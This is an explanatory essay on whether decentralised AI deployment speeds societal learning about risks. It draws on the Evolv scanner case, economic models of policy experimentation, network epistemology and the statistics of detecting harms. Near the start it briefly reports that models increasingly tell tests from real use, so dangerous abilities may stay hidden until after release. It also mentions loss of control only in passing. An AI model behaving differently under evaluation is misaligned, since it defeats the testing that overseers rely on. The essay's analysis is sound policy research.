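# Does Decentralised Deployment Help Societies Learn About AI Risks Faster?

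## What does it mean to learn about risks by deploying a technology?

Learning by deployment means finding out what a technology does, including the harm it causes, by putting it to use. Most products are tested first, but tests cover only the situations their designers think of. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how developers of artificial intelligence (AI) should respond to incidents, names some risks that tests before release will probably miss, such as a model interacting badly with other systems or people misusing it in ways nobody expected. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can stay hidden until after release.

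Many separate organisations now control much of the AI use from which societies might learn. Suppose a thousand school districts each introduce an AI tutor, for different ages and subjects and under different rules. This could amount to a thousand experiments, or to none if no district measures what its pupils knew before and after, or if each district keeps its results to itself.

### Who decides, how fast use grows, and who sees the data

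Deployment is *decentralised* when many bodies decide separately whether, how and under what rules to use a technology. It is *centralised* when one body decides for everyone, whether it releases the technology, withholds it or makes it compulsory. *Staged* deployment widens use in steps, with each step depending on the results of the last. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) describes a form that an AI developer can run alone, starting with small-scale use and expanding it as evidence of the model's safety accumulates. OpenAI's "iterative deployment" is similar in that the company releases successive models early so that it and society can learn from their use. *Pluralistic* deployment deliberately runs several systems or rules side by side so that people can compare them.

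The four terms describe different aspects of deployment. "Centralised" and "decentralised" describe who decides, while "staged" describes how fast use grows. Pluralistic deployment also depends on who sees the data, since nobody can compare two systems after seeing the results of only one. A society can decide each of these separately. A national ministry can put an AI tutor into twenty schools, then two hundred, then all of them, which is centralised and staged. Hospitals can each choose their own software and report every error to a common registry, which is local choice with *pooling*, which means combining reports or data from many sites for joint analysis. If a thousand districts separately decide to buy the same product in the same month, deployment is decentralised but has neither stages nor variety.

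### Five steps, from a first complaint to a correction

A harm in one place improves practice elsewhere only after people notice the harm, find its cause, report it, spread the lesson and correct the practice. A case from American schools shows each of these steps and several ways they can fail.

In March 2022 the school board of Utica, New York, bought AI weapons scanners for 13 schools from Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts firm. The price was $3.7 million, according to the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* (2023). The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023) reports that in October a law enforcement officer at a parents' night walked through a scanner twice with a service revolver without setting off an alarm. When the school asked Evolv about it, the company advised using the highest sensitivity setting. The scanner then identified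 a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb. On 31 October a student walked through the scanner at Proctor High School with a hunting-style knife and stabbed a schoolmate.

Staff had noticed a fault weeks before anyone was hurt, but they had treated it as a settings problem. The district investigated only after the stabbing, and it concluded that Evolv had not designed the system to detect knives. Three more knives later turned up in the district's other schools. Staff found all three because someone tipped them off, and the pupils said they had walked straight through the scanners.

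Other people already had much of this information. The BBC had reported in 2022 that, in one set of tests, the scanner missed 42% of large knives in 24 walk-throughs. A sports-security centre had also written a confidential report on field tests in which the scanners failed to detect knives and a handgun. The Intercept found that Evolv left those failures out of the version it published. Evolv has said that it removed information for security reasons. But the complaint from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, alleges that Evolv worked with the testers to remove negative findings, according to Commissioner Ferguson's summary.

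Districts did share news with each other, though privately and with little visible effect. According to Education Week (2023), officials elsewhere had warned administrators in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, that they had got a Glock handgun past the scanners. Vice News published that warning in August 2022, two months before Utica's officer made much the same discovery. When the BBC later approached seven other districts that used the scanners, five did not respond and two declined to comment. In November 2023, a year after the stabbing, Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS’ new weapons detectors* (2023) reported that Louisville's school district had recently agreed to buy the same firm's machines.

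The problem was corrected piecemeal. Utica put ten metal detectors in Proctor High School but kept the scanners in its other twelve schools because it could not afford to replace them. The FTC, which counted Evolv's scanners in more than 800 schools across 40 states, eventually reached a settlement that barred the firm from making unsupported claims and let certain school customers cancel their contracts. On 31 March 2025, 29 months after the stabbing, Evolv (2025) announced that 60 of the 65 customers who could cancel had kept their contracts.

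That last figure is hard to interpret. It may mean that districts learned of the problem and changed nothing. But Evolv maintained that the regulator had objected to its past marketing and had not challenged the product's core efficacy, and a district that worries mainly about guns might reasonably keep a scanner that misses knives. A scanner in Guilford, North Carolina, did stop a student with a handgun in January 2023. Reporters and regulators also picked out the Evolv case because it went badly, so it cannot tell us how often learning from deployment fails. It does show that people can notice a problem locally within weeks, as they did in Utica, even when every step that depends on others takes years.

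Harms from AI products that people use online may become easier to notice. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used a language model to sort social media complaints by type of harm, including types that official risk frameworks had not yet named. This helps with the first step, noticing, but Utica's problems were mostly in the later steps.

### Three meanings of "faster"

The claim that decentralised deployment helps a society learn faster could mean that the society corrects a problem sooner, that fewer people are harmed before it does, or that it draws fewer wrong conclusions along the way. Improving one of these can make another worse.

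In a hypothetical case, a fault hurts one new user in 10,000, and investigators need ten cases to see the pattern. If a firm releases the product to a million people at once, about a hundred are hurt, and investigators may have their ten cases within days. If the firm admits 10,000 new users a month, the ten cases take about ten months to appear, but only about ten people are hurt. The sudden release reveals the fault sooner but hurts ten times as many people. Accuracy can conflict with both speed and limiting harm. Utica chose its first remedy soon after the first complaint, and it was the wrong one. According to the FTC complaint, school officials also raised the sensitivity after the stabbing, and about half of the alarms were then false.

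Wider use of a technology also can't fully replace time, because some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed, however many people use the product. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which comes from the passage of time at a given scale. Scaling up risks irreversibly spreading something dangerous, while waiting delays the benefits.

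Koh and Sanguanmoo model this trade-off formally. A technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. At each date a firm chooses how far to scale it up, and it can never scale back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, either because it bears less of the harm or because it captures more of the gain. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask which policy gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, however the firm learns and whatever its bias toward risk. They find that it is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on scale at each date that changes as new information arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. If the firm stays below the cap, it does so because it sees some value in waiting to learn more. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than the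 regulator, society should want it to wait too.

This is a formal argument for staged deployment, and a fairly strong one where use is irreversible. It assumes that the regulator can observe and cap the scale of use. It also models only one firm and one regulator, so it does not show whether a thousand separate adopters would learn more than a single adopter would.

### The case for many trials

The classic argument on that point is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). In 1925 Oklahoma had declared the manufacture and sale of ice a public business and let a state commission refuse a licence wherever existing plants met the local need. A licensed company sued to stop Liebmann from making and selling ice without a licence, but the majority ruled for him and struck the restriction down. Brandeis argued that science and invention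 had advanced by trial and error and that economic policy needed the same freedom. A single state could "serve as a laboratory" and try something new "without risk to the rest of the country". Economists still start from this picture, which *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) describes as one where states experiment freely and others may follow depending on the results.

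People quote Brandeis's comparison of states to laboratories more often than his condition that the experiment put nobody outside the state at risk. Oklahoma's ice law met that condition fairly well. Brandeis's footnotes explain that ice was expensive to ship relative to its value and lost weight on the way, so a bad law would mostly hurt Oklahomans. Software crosses state lines at almost no cost. Brandeis also argued in the passage that states should be allowed to experiment, but he didn't say who would measure the results or how other states would learn of them. By the time of the ruling, Arkansas had already passed a similar law, and legislators in five more states had introduced bills.

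Ironically, as Giberson (2012) points out, Oklahoma's experiment denied private ice makers the right to experiment. Whether a decision counts as decentralised therefore depends on what it is compared with. Oklahoma's law was decentralised compared with a federal rule, but centralised compared with letting each ice maker decide.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason for local decisions in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for cargo. A central authority relies on statistics, which combine cases that differ in ways that matter locally. Hayek concluded that the people who have this local knowledge should make the decisions that depend on it. In schools, his argument gives good reason to think that a teacher will notice sooner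 than a ministry that a tutoring program confuses a particular class.

Hayek's argument for decentralisation carries over to risk only in part, for reasons he gives himself. He accepted that a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to judge scientific knowledge, and whether a scanner can detect knives is a general fact about a product, the same in Utica as in Louisville. He also wrote that decentralisation "answers only part of our problem", because the person on the spot needs to know what is happening elsewhere. In markets, prices convey this information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere economise without knowing why. Louisville had no comparable signal of what Utica had found out. Where prices don't convey information about a harm, some other arrangement has to, and Hayek's argument gives no reason to expect one to arise on its own.

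### Collingridge's dilemma

The classic worry about learning from use concerns timing. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that a technology is easy to control in its early stages, but too little is known then about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life, which also makes it hard to change. Utica faced a small version of this dilemma within months. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for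 conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Collingridge thought societies could still control technology. Since nobody can foresee every error, he wanted decisions that people could correct quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling report that he advised keeping several options open, choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from a mistake, and preferring many small units to a few large ones that need long lead times, a lot of capital and special infrastructure. When the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs.

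Collingridge's preference for small units of technology gives some support to decentralised deployment, but many small buyers can all depend on one large supplier. He also thought that competition could narrow the range of options when rivals race to perfect the same design and stop exploring others. Genus and Stirling point out that he wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or give them real influence.

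### The AI risks in question

How much these arguments matter depends on the harm. Bad advice from a chatbot usually hurts the person who asked, who may well complain, so this harm is easier to learn about through use than most. Harm to a pupil's learning is harder to notice. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and a pupil whose reasoning has weakened may be especially unlikely to report it. With misuse, such as fraud, cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, the victims may live far from whoever chose to release or adopt the system, so Brandeis's condition fails. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, threatens the ability to correct mistakes. Correction is already difficult for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a developer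 that discovers a fault after release cannot recall the copies.

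## Do independent governments experiment enough?

Brandeis imagined a "courageous State" that would try something new while the others watched. But watching is easier and less risky than trying, so a state that cares only about its own citizens may prefer to let another go first.

Suppose two school districts are considering the same untested reading programme. The district that runs a trial gives up 3 units of benefit, and the programme has an even chance of working. If it works, both districts can adopt it and each gains 4 units. A district deciding for itself expects to gain only 2 (half of 4), so it doesn't run the trial. Together, the two districts expect to gain 4 and give up 3, so they should run it. The trial doesn't happen, even though each district has judged its own interests correctly.

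Economists call this *free-riding*, which here means waiting for others to pay for a trial and then copying the result. It gets worse as the number of districts grows. With fifty districts, the trial has an expected value of 100 to all of them combined, but still only 2 to the district that runs it. Cheaper trials help, but perhaps not enough. At a cost of 1.5, a district would run the trial if it were sure that nobody else would, because it would expect to gain 0.5. But it would expect to gain 2 if another district ran the trial, so each may wait for the other. A payment between the districts could solve the original problem. If the neighbour contributes 1.5 towards the cost of 3, each district expects to gain 0.5.

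### How many trials?

Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, studied free-riding in a model with two regions and two periods. Each region can keep a policy whose results everyone knows or try a new one. The new policy's result depends partly on luck and partly on a lasting effect, which may differ between the regions but is usually correlated across them. After the first period, both regions see the results, and each chooses whichever policy now looks better. A region may therefore benefit from trying a new policy even if it expects that policy to do slightly worse than the old one, because it can drop a failure after one period and keep a success.

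A region usually gains less from its own trial when its neighbour is already running one, so separate governments tend to experiment less. A central government considers what both regions would learn, but Strumpf assumes that it must use the same policy everywhere. Among his reasons are that voters may block a plan that gives their region the least promising trial, and that a central government may struggle to monitor many policies at once.

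Under these assumptions, the answer depends on how alike the regions are. If a policy that works in one will probably work in the other, the centre experiments more, because a uniform trial suits both regions and each local government has more to gain from watching its neighbour. If the regions differ a lot, local governments experiment more. Adding regions makes the centre more likely to experiment more than local governments do, since each of them has more neighbours to watch. Strumpf also found that improving a policy's prospects can reduce the number of trials. Once a policy looks good enough in one region that its government will certainly try it, the neighbour may stop experimenting and wait for the result.

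Ambitious governors may experiment more to make a name by being first, but Strumpf shows that this depends on what voters reward. Governors run more trials if voters reward the most successful new policy, but fewer if voters reward the best results this year, by whatever means, because the familiar policy is safer in the short run.

This model's weak point is its assumption that a central government must treat every region alike. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, point out that central governments routinely vary their policies by place. China has long run local trials from the centre, and a 2003 survey counted well over 100 pilot schemes in Britain in the previous five years. One scheme, run in 15 areas, offered young people money to stay in school. The survey also included a concern that Britain might soon run out of untouched places for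 trials.

Cai and Treisman therefore let the centre choose a separate policy for each of three districts, and they make politicians compete for votes. A new policy brings a gain if it succeeds and a loss if it fails. Everyone sees the results after the first period, and a district that copies a success gets some or all of the original benefit. A candidate for local office needs only local votes, so he or she ignores what other districts would learn. A candidate for national office has to win two of the three districts, so he or she cares about what those two can learn from each other, but can experiment on the third without needing its votes.

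In this model, a central government runs at least as many trials as separate governments would, except in a narrow range of cases, and sometimes more than would be best for the country. The difference grows with the number of districts. Suppose a trial has an even chance of success, a failure loses one and a half times what a success gains, the two periods count equally and successes transfer perfectly. If every district is equally likely to experiment, Cai and Treisman's formula gives an average of about 1.8 trials among three districts and 1.4 among 1,001. A central government would run at least 500 trials across 1,001 districts, because a candidate who proposed fewer would lose to a rival who offered the majority more trials to learn from.

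Running five hundred trials is not ideal when a failure does more harm than a success does good. The same model in which separate governments experiment too little also shows why experimenting less might protect people. Cai and Treisman conclude that decentralisation can be the better system when trials are risky and their lessons are of little use elsewhere, because it holds experiments back. Brandeis, by contrast, defended local control because it allows experiments.

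### Which trials?

The number of trials matters less if they all test the same thing. The two models seem to contradict each other on whether separate governments would do this. When Strumpf adds another new policy to his model, separate governments may each try a different one, because a region can free-ride on its neighbour's trial and so learns more by testing something else. Cai and Treisman find that separate governments may all pick the most promising trial, leaving other options with reasonable chances untested.

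A small example shows why they disagree. Two districts, East and West, will each try a new programme for a year. The next year, each will use whatever worked in either district, or return to its old practice if nothing did. A programme that works in one district works in the other. East has chosen programme A, which has an even chance of working. If West also picks A, it has an even chance of a good year in both years, so it can expect one good year in total. If West instead picks programme B, which also has an even chance of working, its chance of a good year rises to three quarters in the second year, because the districts have two chances of finding something that works. West can then expect 1.25 good years, so it chooses B, as Strumpf's model would suggest.

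Now suppose B has only a 30% chance of working. If West tests B, it can expect 0.3 good years in the first year and 0.65 in the second, or 0.95 in total, so it copies East's choice instead. But testing both programmes would give the two districts 2.1 good years between them, compared with 2.0 if West copies East, because East would also benefit from what West learned about B. A central government that cared about both districts and could treat them differently would test both programmes.

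The disagreement about variety therefore comes mainly from different assumptions about how promising the options look. Strumpf assumes that the new policies look equally good, so a region gives up nothing by choosing a different one from its neighbours. Cai and Treisman assume that one looks better, so a region that tries another makes a sacrifice that benefits its neighbours. The disagreement also depends on what the central government can do. In Strumpf's model it can test only one policy at a time, so only separate governments can produce variety, whereas in Cai and Treisman's it can deliberately test several. For school software, this suggests that districts might choose a range of products when several look equally good, but mostly choose the same one when it has a clearly better reputation, whether or not it deserves it.

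Governments can also choose different policies to keep their neighbours from copying them. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models two districts, each with an ideal policy somewhere on a line, which might run from strict to lenient. Each district picks a policy on the line, then decides whether to pay for a trial that might improve it. After seeing the results, each district keeps its own policy or switches to its neighbour's. Switching is less attractive the further the neighbour's policy is from the district's ideal.

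Both districts benefit when each moves its trial some way towards the other's ideal policy, because a success in one is then useful in both. Callander and Harstad find that self-interested districts never do this in the basic model and often do the opposite. Each district wants its neighbour to run a trial too, and the neighbour is less likely to do so if it can easily copy. The district therefore chooses a policy its neighbour will dislike, sometimes moving past its own ideal, away from its neighbour's. The more alike the districts are, the further apart they must push their policies. When they are very alike, the distortion needed is too great to be worthwhile, and only one of them experiments. Some difference between districts can therefore be better than none, because it discourages copying without either district having to distort its policy.

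Callander and Harstad then add what they call a "clumsy" central government. It can't order trials, but once the results are in, it imposes one district's policy on both. Imposing a single policy at that stage does more harm than good, because a district may have to give up something that works, but the prospect of it can improve what districts do earlier. A district that doesn't experiment may end up with its neighbour's policy, possibly a failed one, so it has more reason to find a success of its own. In Andrews's (2015) account of the research, Callander's real example is the Massachusetts health insurance reform, parts of which Congress later made national law in the Affordable Care Act.

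This works only under narrow conditions. Decentralisation is always better once the number of districts reaches one divided by the chance that a trial succeeds. The clumsy centre can therefore improve matters for two districts only if trials succeed less than half the time, and for fifty states only if they succeed less than 2% of the time. Strumpf found, as did Cai and Treisman, that having more districts favours the centre, but in their models the centre orders the trials. In Callander and Harstad's model, the centre only picks a winner afterwards. When there are many districts, another one will probably succeed, so each has less reason to try.

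Payments work better. Callander and Harstad show that if a district must pay to copy a neighbour's policy, a suitable payment can produce the best possible outcome under decentralisation, which a central government that imposes uniformity can never reach. But these payments reward only successful policies. A district that finds a product harms its pupils gives its neighbours a valuable warning but receives no payment, because they won't copy its policy. A scheme meant to encourage learning about risks would have to pay for the trial or the report, whatever the result.

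### Is it always better to share?

In all three models, every government can see the results. In practice someone has to collect them, and Cai and Treisman suggest that a central body can do this more efficiently than if each government surveyed all the others. They cite John Stuart Mill, who wrote that "Power may be localized, but knowledge, to be most useful, must be centralized".

Sharing everything at once can also mislead a group. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman imagines four medical researchers choosing between an established treatment and a new one that is in fact better. At first, they put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they favour, so only the last two try the new one. By bad luck, both get results that count slightly against it. Each result had a 40% chance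 of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

The four then share their results and revise their estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All are now below half, so all four researchers use the old treatment. Because doctors already know how well the old treatment works, the researchers learn nothing about the new one by using it, and the group never discovers its mistake. The chance of this bad luck is 0.4 times 0.4, or 16%. If the most hopeful researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 56%, and she would have tried the new treatment again.

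Zollman then ran computer simulations of small groups. In some, the members formed a ring and saw only the results of the person on either side. In others, everyone saw everyone's results. He gave the members random starting beliefs and ran each simulation until they had all abandoned the new option or become almost certain that it was better. Across 10,000 runs of each arrangement, the rings settled on the better option more often, but the fully connected groups reached it much sooner. He also tested every possible network of three to six members. Among the six-member networks, the share of possible links in use predicted success better than any other common measure, and networks with fewer links did better. Unlucky results reached fewer members in sparse networks, so someone was usually still trying the new option when better results came in.

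In a further version from 2010, Zollman found that stubborn starting opinions could protect a group in the same way, because stubborn members keep testing an option that others have dropped. But Zollman also warned that stubbornness and limited information together keep a group divided for too long and do worse than either alone.

These groups go wrong by giving up on a good option after early bad results. When the new option is worse, Zollman notes, the group always finds out in the end, because the people using it keep producing evidence against it. More links only speed this up. The model therefore gives no reason to withhold reports of a real harm from neighbours. The danger is false alarms, which could drive a useful technology out of use everywhere before anyone has tested it properly.

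Even that danger may be limited to hard cases. In Zollman's main simulations, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tests other values. With ten learners who each made 1,000 attempts a round, the rings' advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Isolation also helped larger groups less. With 100 learners and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected groups found the better option in 99.12% of runs and the rings in 100%, but the rings took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected groups.

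Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sharing less helps only when there are few learners, they collect little data at a time, and the options are nearly equal. They add that good data is scarce in these situations, so withholding it is an odd remedy. A better remedy would be to share everything and either have some learners keep testing the option that looks worse or require more evidence before anyone drops it.

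The debate has moved some way towards this view. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field, Zollman (2025) accepts that variety matters little when a problem is easy. He also reports laboratory experiments in which people searched for the best of many solutions, and limiting what they saw of each other's work sometimes improved the group's results. But maintaining variety delays agreement. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) count this delay as a harm in itself when a good answer is already available.

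Nobody knows which real communities fall in the range where isolation helps, as Rosenstock and colleagues acknowledge. School districts could fall inside or outside it. There are thousands of them, which favours sharing, but each may get only one small batch of results a year, and competing products may differ very little, which both favour isolation. In either case, sharing all results while a few sites agree to continue their trials looks safer than keeping districts from seeing each other's results. That would be a modest form of pluralistic deployment, and the sites would probably need to be paid, since continuing would burden them and mostly benefit others.

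### Harms that cross borders and trials nobody planned

The argument that separate governments experiment too little assumes that a failed trial hurts only the place that ran it. Cai and Treisman drop this assumption in an extension of their model, using the example of a district that loosens its pollution rules to attract investment and sends smoke into other districts. Separate governments ignore the damage to their neighbours, so its size doesn't affect how many trials they run. A central government that needs votes in several districts takes the damage into account and experiments less.

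A variation on the reading programme example shows this. Suppose a trial of looser pollution rules costs a district 1, has an even chance of bringing each of two districts 4, and causes 5 in damage to the neighbouring district. The district running the trial expects to gain 2 at a cost of 1, so it goes ahead, even though the two districts together expect to gain 4 and lose 6. Local control therefore leads to too many trials here, whereas free-riding led to too few in the original example. The same danger arises when one actor can release a technology whose effects reach everyone.

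In the models, governments also know when they are experimenting. Each government decides whether to run a trial, and everyone can see the results by the next period. But Utica bought its weapons scanners to keep weapons out of its schools, not to find out whether scanners work, and other districts had no routine way of seeing how well the scanners performed. Most organisations that adopt a new product are probably in the same position.

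When governments want a product for its own sake, free-riding may do little to slow its spread. But they are likely to neglect evaluation, such as testing pupils before and after, keeping a comparison group or publishing a disappointing result. This work costs the district that does it and mostly helps others. Suppose the two districts in the first example have both already bought an AI tutor, and a proper evaluation costs 3. It has an even chance of finding a fault, and correcting the fault would be worth 4 to each district. As before, each district expects to gain only 2 from the evaluation, so both go on using the tutor and neither pays to evaluate it.

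## How much use does it take to reveal a harm?

Even a district that pays for an evaluation may have too few pupils to learn anything from it. The number it needs depends on the harm, since some harms are severe but affect very few people, while others affect almost everyone slightly.

### Rare harms

Suppose a product seriously harms each user with probability p over a year. If harms to different users are independent, the chance that none of n users is seriously harmed is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is seriously harmed is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Independence is a strong assumption when many schools rely on the same AI model, since one faulty update could hurt many pupils at once.

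The same formula shows how little a clean record proves. If (1 − p)^n equals 5%, then p is about 3/n, so when none of n users has been harmed, we can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A school with 300 users and no incidents can rule out rates above about 1 in 100, but not a rate of 1 in 200. Drug regulators rely on the rule, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make a side effect look more common than it is. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a count of zero also means little unless we know how thoroughly anyone looked for harm and for how long.

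Suppose an AI tutor triggers a mental-health crisis in 1 of every 50,000 pupils who use it for a year, and 100 districts each have 5,000 users.

| | One district | All 100 districts pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Expected cases in a year | 0.1 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one case | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| Chance of two or more cases | 0.5% | over 99.9% |
| Highest rate that a year without cases leaves open | about 1 in 1,700 | about 1 in 170,000 |

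About ninety of the hundred districts see no cases in a year, which leaves each of them unable to rule out a rate thirty times the true one. Most of the others see one case, and on average fewer than one district sees two. Staff who know of only one pupil in crisis can probably think of a local explanation, such as exams or trouble at home. Someone with all ten reports could notice that the pupils had been using the same product, but a single district would need about a century to see ten cases of its own.

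Pooling only works if staff report the cases they see. If they report one in ten, the whole pool would receive one report a year on average. For medicines, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests multiplying the number of observed cases by up to ten and repeating the analysis, to see whether under-reporting could change the conclusion.

The same arithmetic applies when AI developers test a model before release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a given bad behaviour, even if it hasn't done so yet, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to forecast the risk over a larger number. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of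 their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. This method could reveal some rare failures before anyone is hurt, but only if the developer knows which behaviour to look for and the test queries resemble real ones.

### Telling a harm from a coincidence

Pupils who never use an AI tutor have mental-health crises too. If 1 pupil in 5,000 has one in an ordinary year, the 500,000 users would have about 100 crises without the tutor and 110 with it. Counts like these typically vary from year to year by about their square root, which here is 10. Even if the tutor were harmless, there would be 110 or more crises in about one year in six. With pooling and an exactly known background rate, it would still take about 4 million users to have an 80% chance of recognising the increase.

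The harm is much easier to detect if the tutor causes an unusual kind of crisis that normally affects only 1 pupil in 500,000. We would expect one case in the pool without the tutor and eleven with it, and the chance of seeing eleven by coincidence is about one in 100 million. A precise description of each case can therefore do more to reveal a harm than millions of extra users. A district that reports only "pupil in crisis" loses most of this information.

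Vaccine safety monitors routinely make this kind of comparison. They compare the number of illnesses reported after vaccination with the number that background rates would predict, as *Background incidence rates from electronic healthcare databases for vaccine safety monitoring* explains. The expected number can be surprisingly large. *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* uses the rate among Beijing men aged 25 and over to estimate that about seven in every million vaccinated people would suffer sudden cardiac death within a week by coincidence. In 2006 Israel paused its flu vaccination campaign after four people died within 24 hours of vaccination. The campaign resumed once investigators had established that the deaths were coincidental. The patients' age and existing illnesses had already put them at high risk.

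Finding the right background rate is difficult. *Characterizing the incidence of adverse events of special interest for COVID-19 vaccines* drew on thirteen databases in eight countries, covering 126.7 million people, and the rates still varied greatly by database, age and sex. Schools would need to have counted crises in the same way before they introduced the tutor, and most of them probably didn't.

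### Small harms to many pupils

An AI tutor might also make nearly every pupil learn slightly less. Researchers measure such effects in standard deviations (SD), which describe how widely scores are spread. A loss of 0.1 SD would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. No teacher could detect that by watching one pupil, so finding it requires comparing groups of pupils.

The *statistical power* of a study is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. If they assign pupils individually by lottery to use the tutor or not, the number they need in each group is

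n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, and the 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages. Since the formula divides by the square of the effect, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pupils. A district with 5,000 pupils could run this trial alone.

Schools often adopt software for all their pupils at once, though, so researchers usually have to assign whole schools. Pupils at one school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so their scores are more alike than those of pupils picked at random. The *intraclass correlation*, r, measures this likeness as the share of variation in scores that lies between schools. Hedges and Hedberg, in *Intraclass Correlation Values for Planning Group Randomized Trials in Education*, show that it multiplies the variance of an average by a *design effect* of 1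 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of pupils per school. With 100 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.15, the design effect is 15.85, so each group now needs about 24,900 pupils, or roughly 250 schools.

A hundred pupils at one school provide about as much information as six unrelated pupils would. Adding pupils at that school hardly helps, because even an enormous school would provide less information than seven unrelated pupils, so the trial needs more schools.

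A correlation of 0.15 is realistic, and perhaps a little low for the United States. *Intraclass Correlations and Covariate Outcome Correlations* (Hedges and Hedberg, 2013) found averages of 0.20 for mathematics and 0.17 for reading in seven states. For England, *Improving Power Calculations in Educational Trials* (Singh, Uwimpuhwe and colleagues, 2023) reports typical values from 0.03 to 0.16, depending on age, subject and the sample of schools. With 100 pupils per school, a correlation of 0.20 would raise the number of schools needed per group to about 330, and 0.03 would lower it to about 60.

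Adjusting for pupils' earlier test scores greatly reduces the number of schools a trial needs. In the seven states, the previous year's mathematics scores explained 80% of the variation between schools and 64% of the variation within them. With this adjustment, the trial with a correlation of 0.15 needs about 52 schools per group instead of 250. The reduction is smaller when the earlier scores are older. English pupils sit national tests several years apart, and Singh and colleagues calculate that, even with earlier scores, detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes between 180 and more than 300 schools in total, with at least 30 pupils in each.

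Many real trials are too small to detect effects of this size. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, reviewed 141 large randomised trials in Britain and the United States, involving 1.2 million pupils in total. The average effect was a gain of 0.06 SD, which gives a random pupil in the programme a 51.7% chance of outscoring a random pupil outside it (Loughborough University, *Uninformative trials and their causes*). The 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of effects compatible with the data, were 0.30 SD wide on average. A trial with these average results couldn't rule out either a loss of 0.09 SD or a gain of 0.21 SD.

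Suppose the hundred districts each run their own trial of a tutor that lowers scores by 0.1 SD. Each has fifty schools with 100 users, assigns half of them to the tutor by lottery, and has no earlier scores. With a correlation of 0.15, each trial has only a 14% chance of detecting the harm. About 86 districts would report no significant effect, and anyone who just counted those reports would conclude that the tutor was safe. Combining the results would leave no reasonable doubt that it lowers scores. Many trials of COVID-19 treatments were likewise too small to be conclusive alone. Districts therefore need to share their estimates, even inconclusive ones, and use tests similar enough to combine.

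### What a delay costs

Use keeps growing while people investigate a harm. If use doubles every d months and a correction takes L months, use grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in the meantime. For example, if use doubles every three months and a correction takes a year, use grows by a factor of 2^4, or 16.

When use doubles at a steady rate, cumulative use doubles at the same rate. If investigators recognise a pattern after ten cases and the correction arrives four doublings later, there will be 160 cases by then, 150 of them after the pattern was recognised. Freezing use at its current level as soon as the pattern was recognised would keep the total to about 38, if the risk per month of use stayed the same. Most of the benefit of a pause therefore comes before anyone has found the cause.

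If districts don't pool their cases, they recognise a harm later as well as correct it later. If use grows equally fast everywhere, a typical one of the hundred districts won't have ten cases of its own until total use is a hundred times what it was when all the districts together had ten. If use doubles every three months, that takes another 20 months, by which time there have been about a thousand cases across all the districts.

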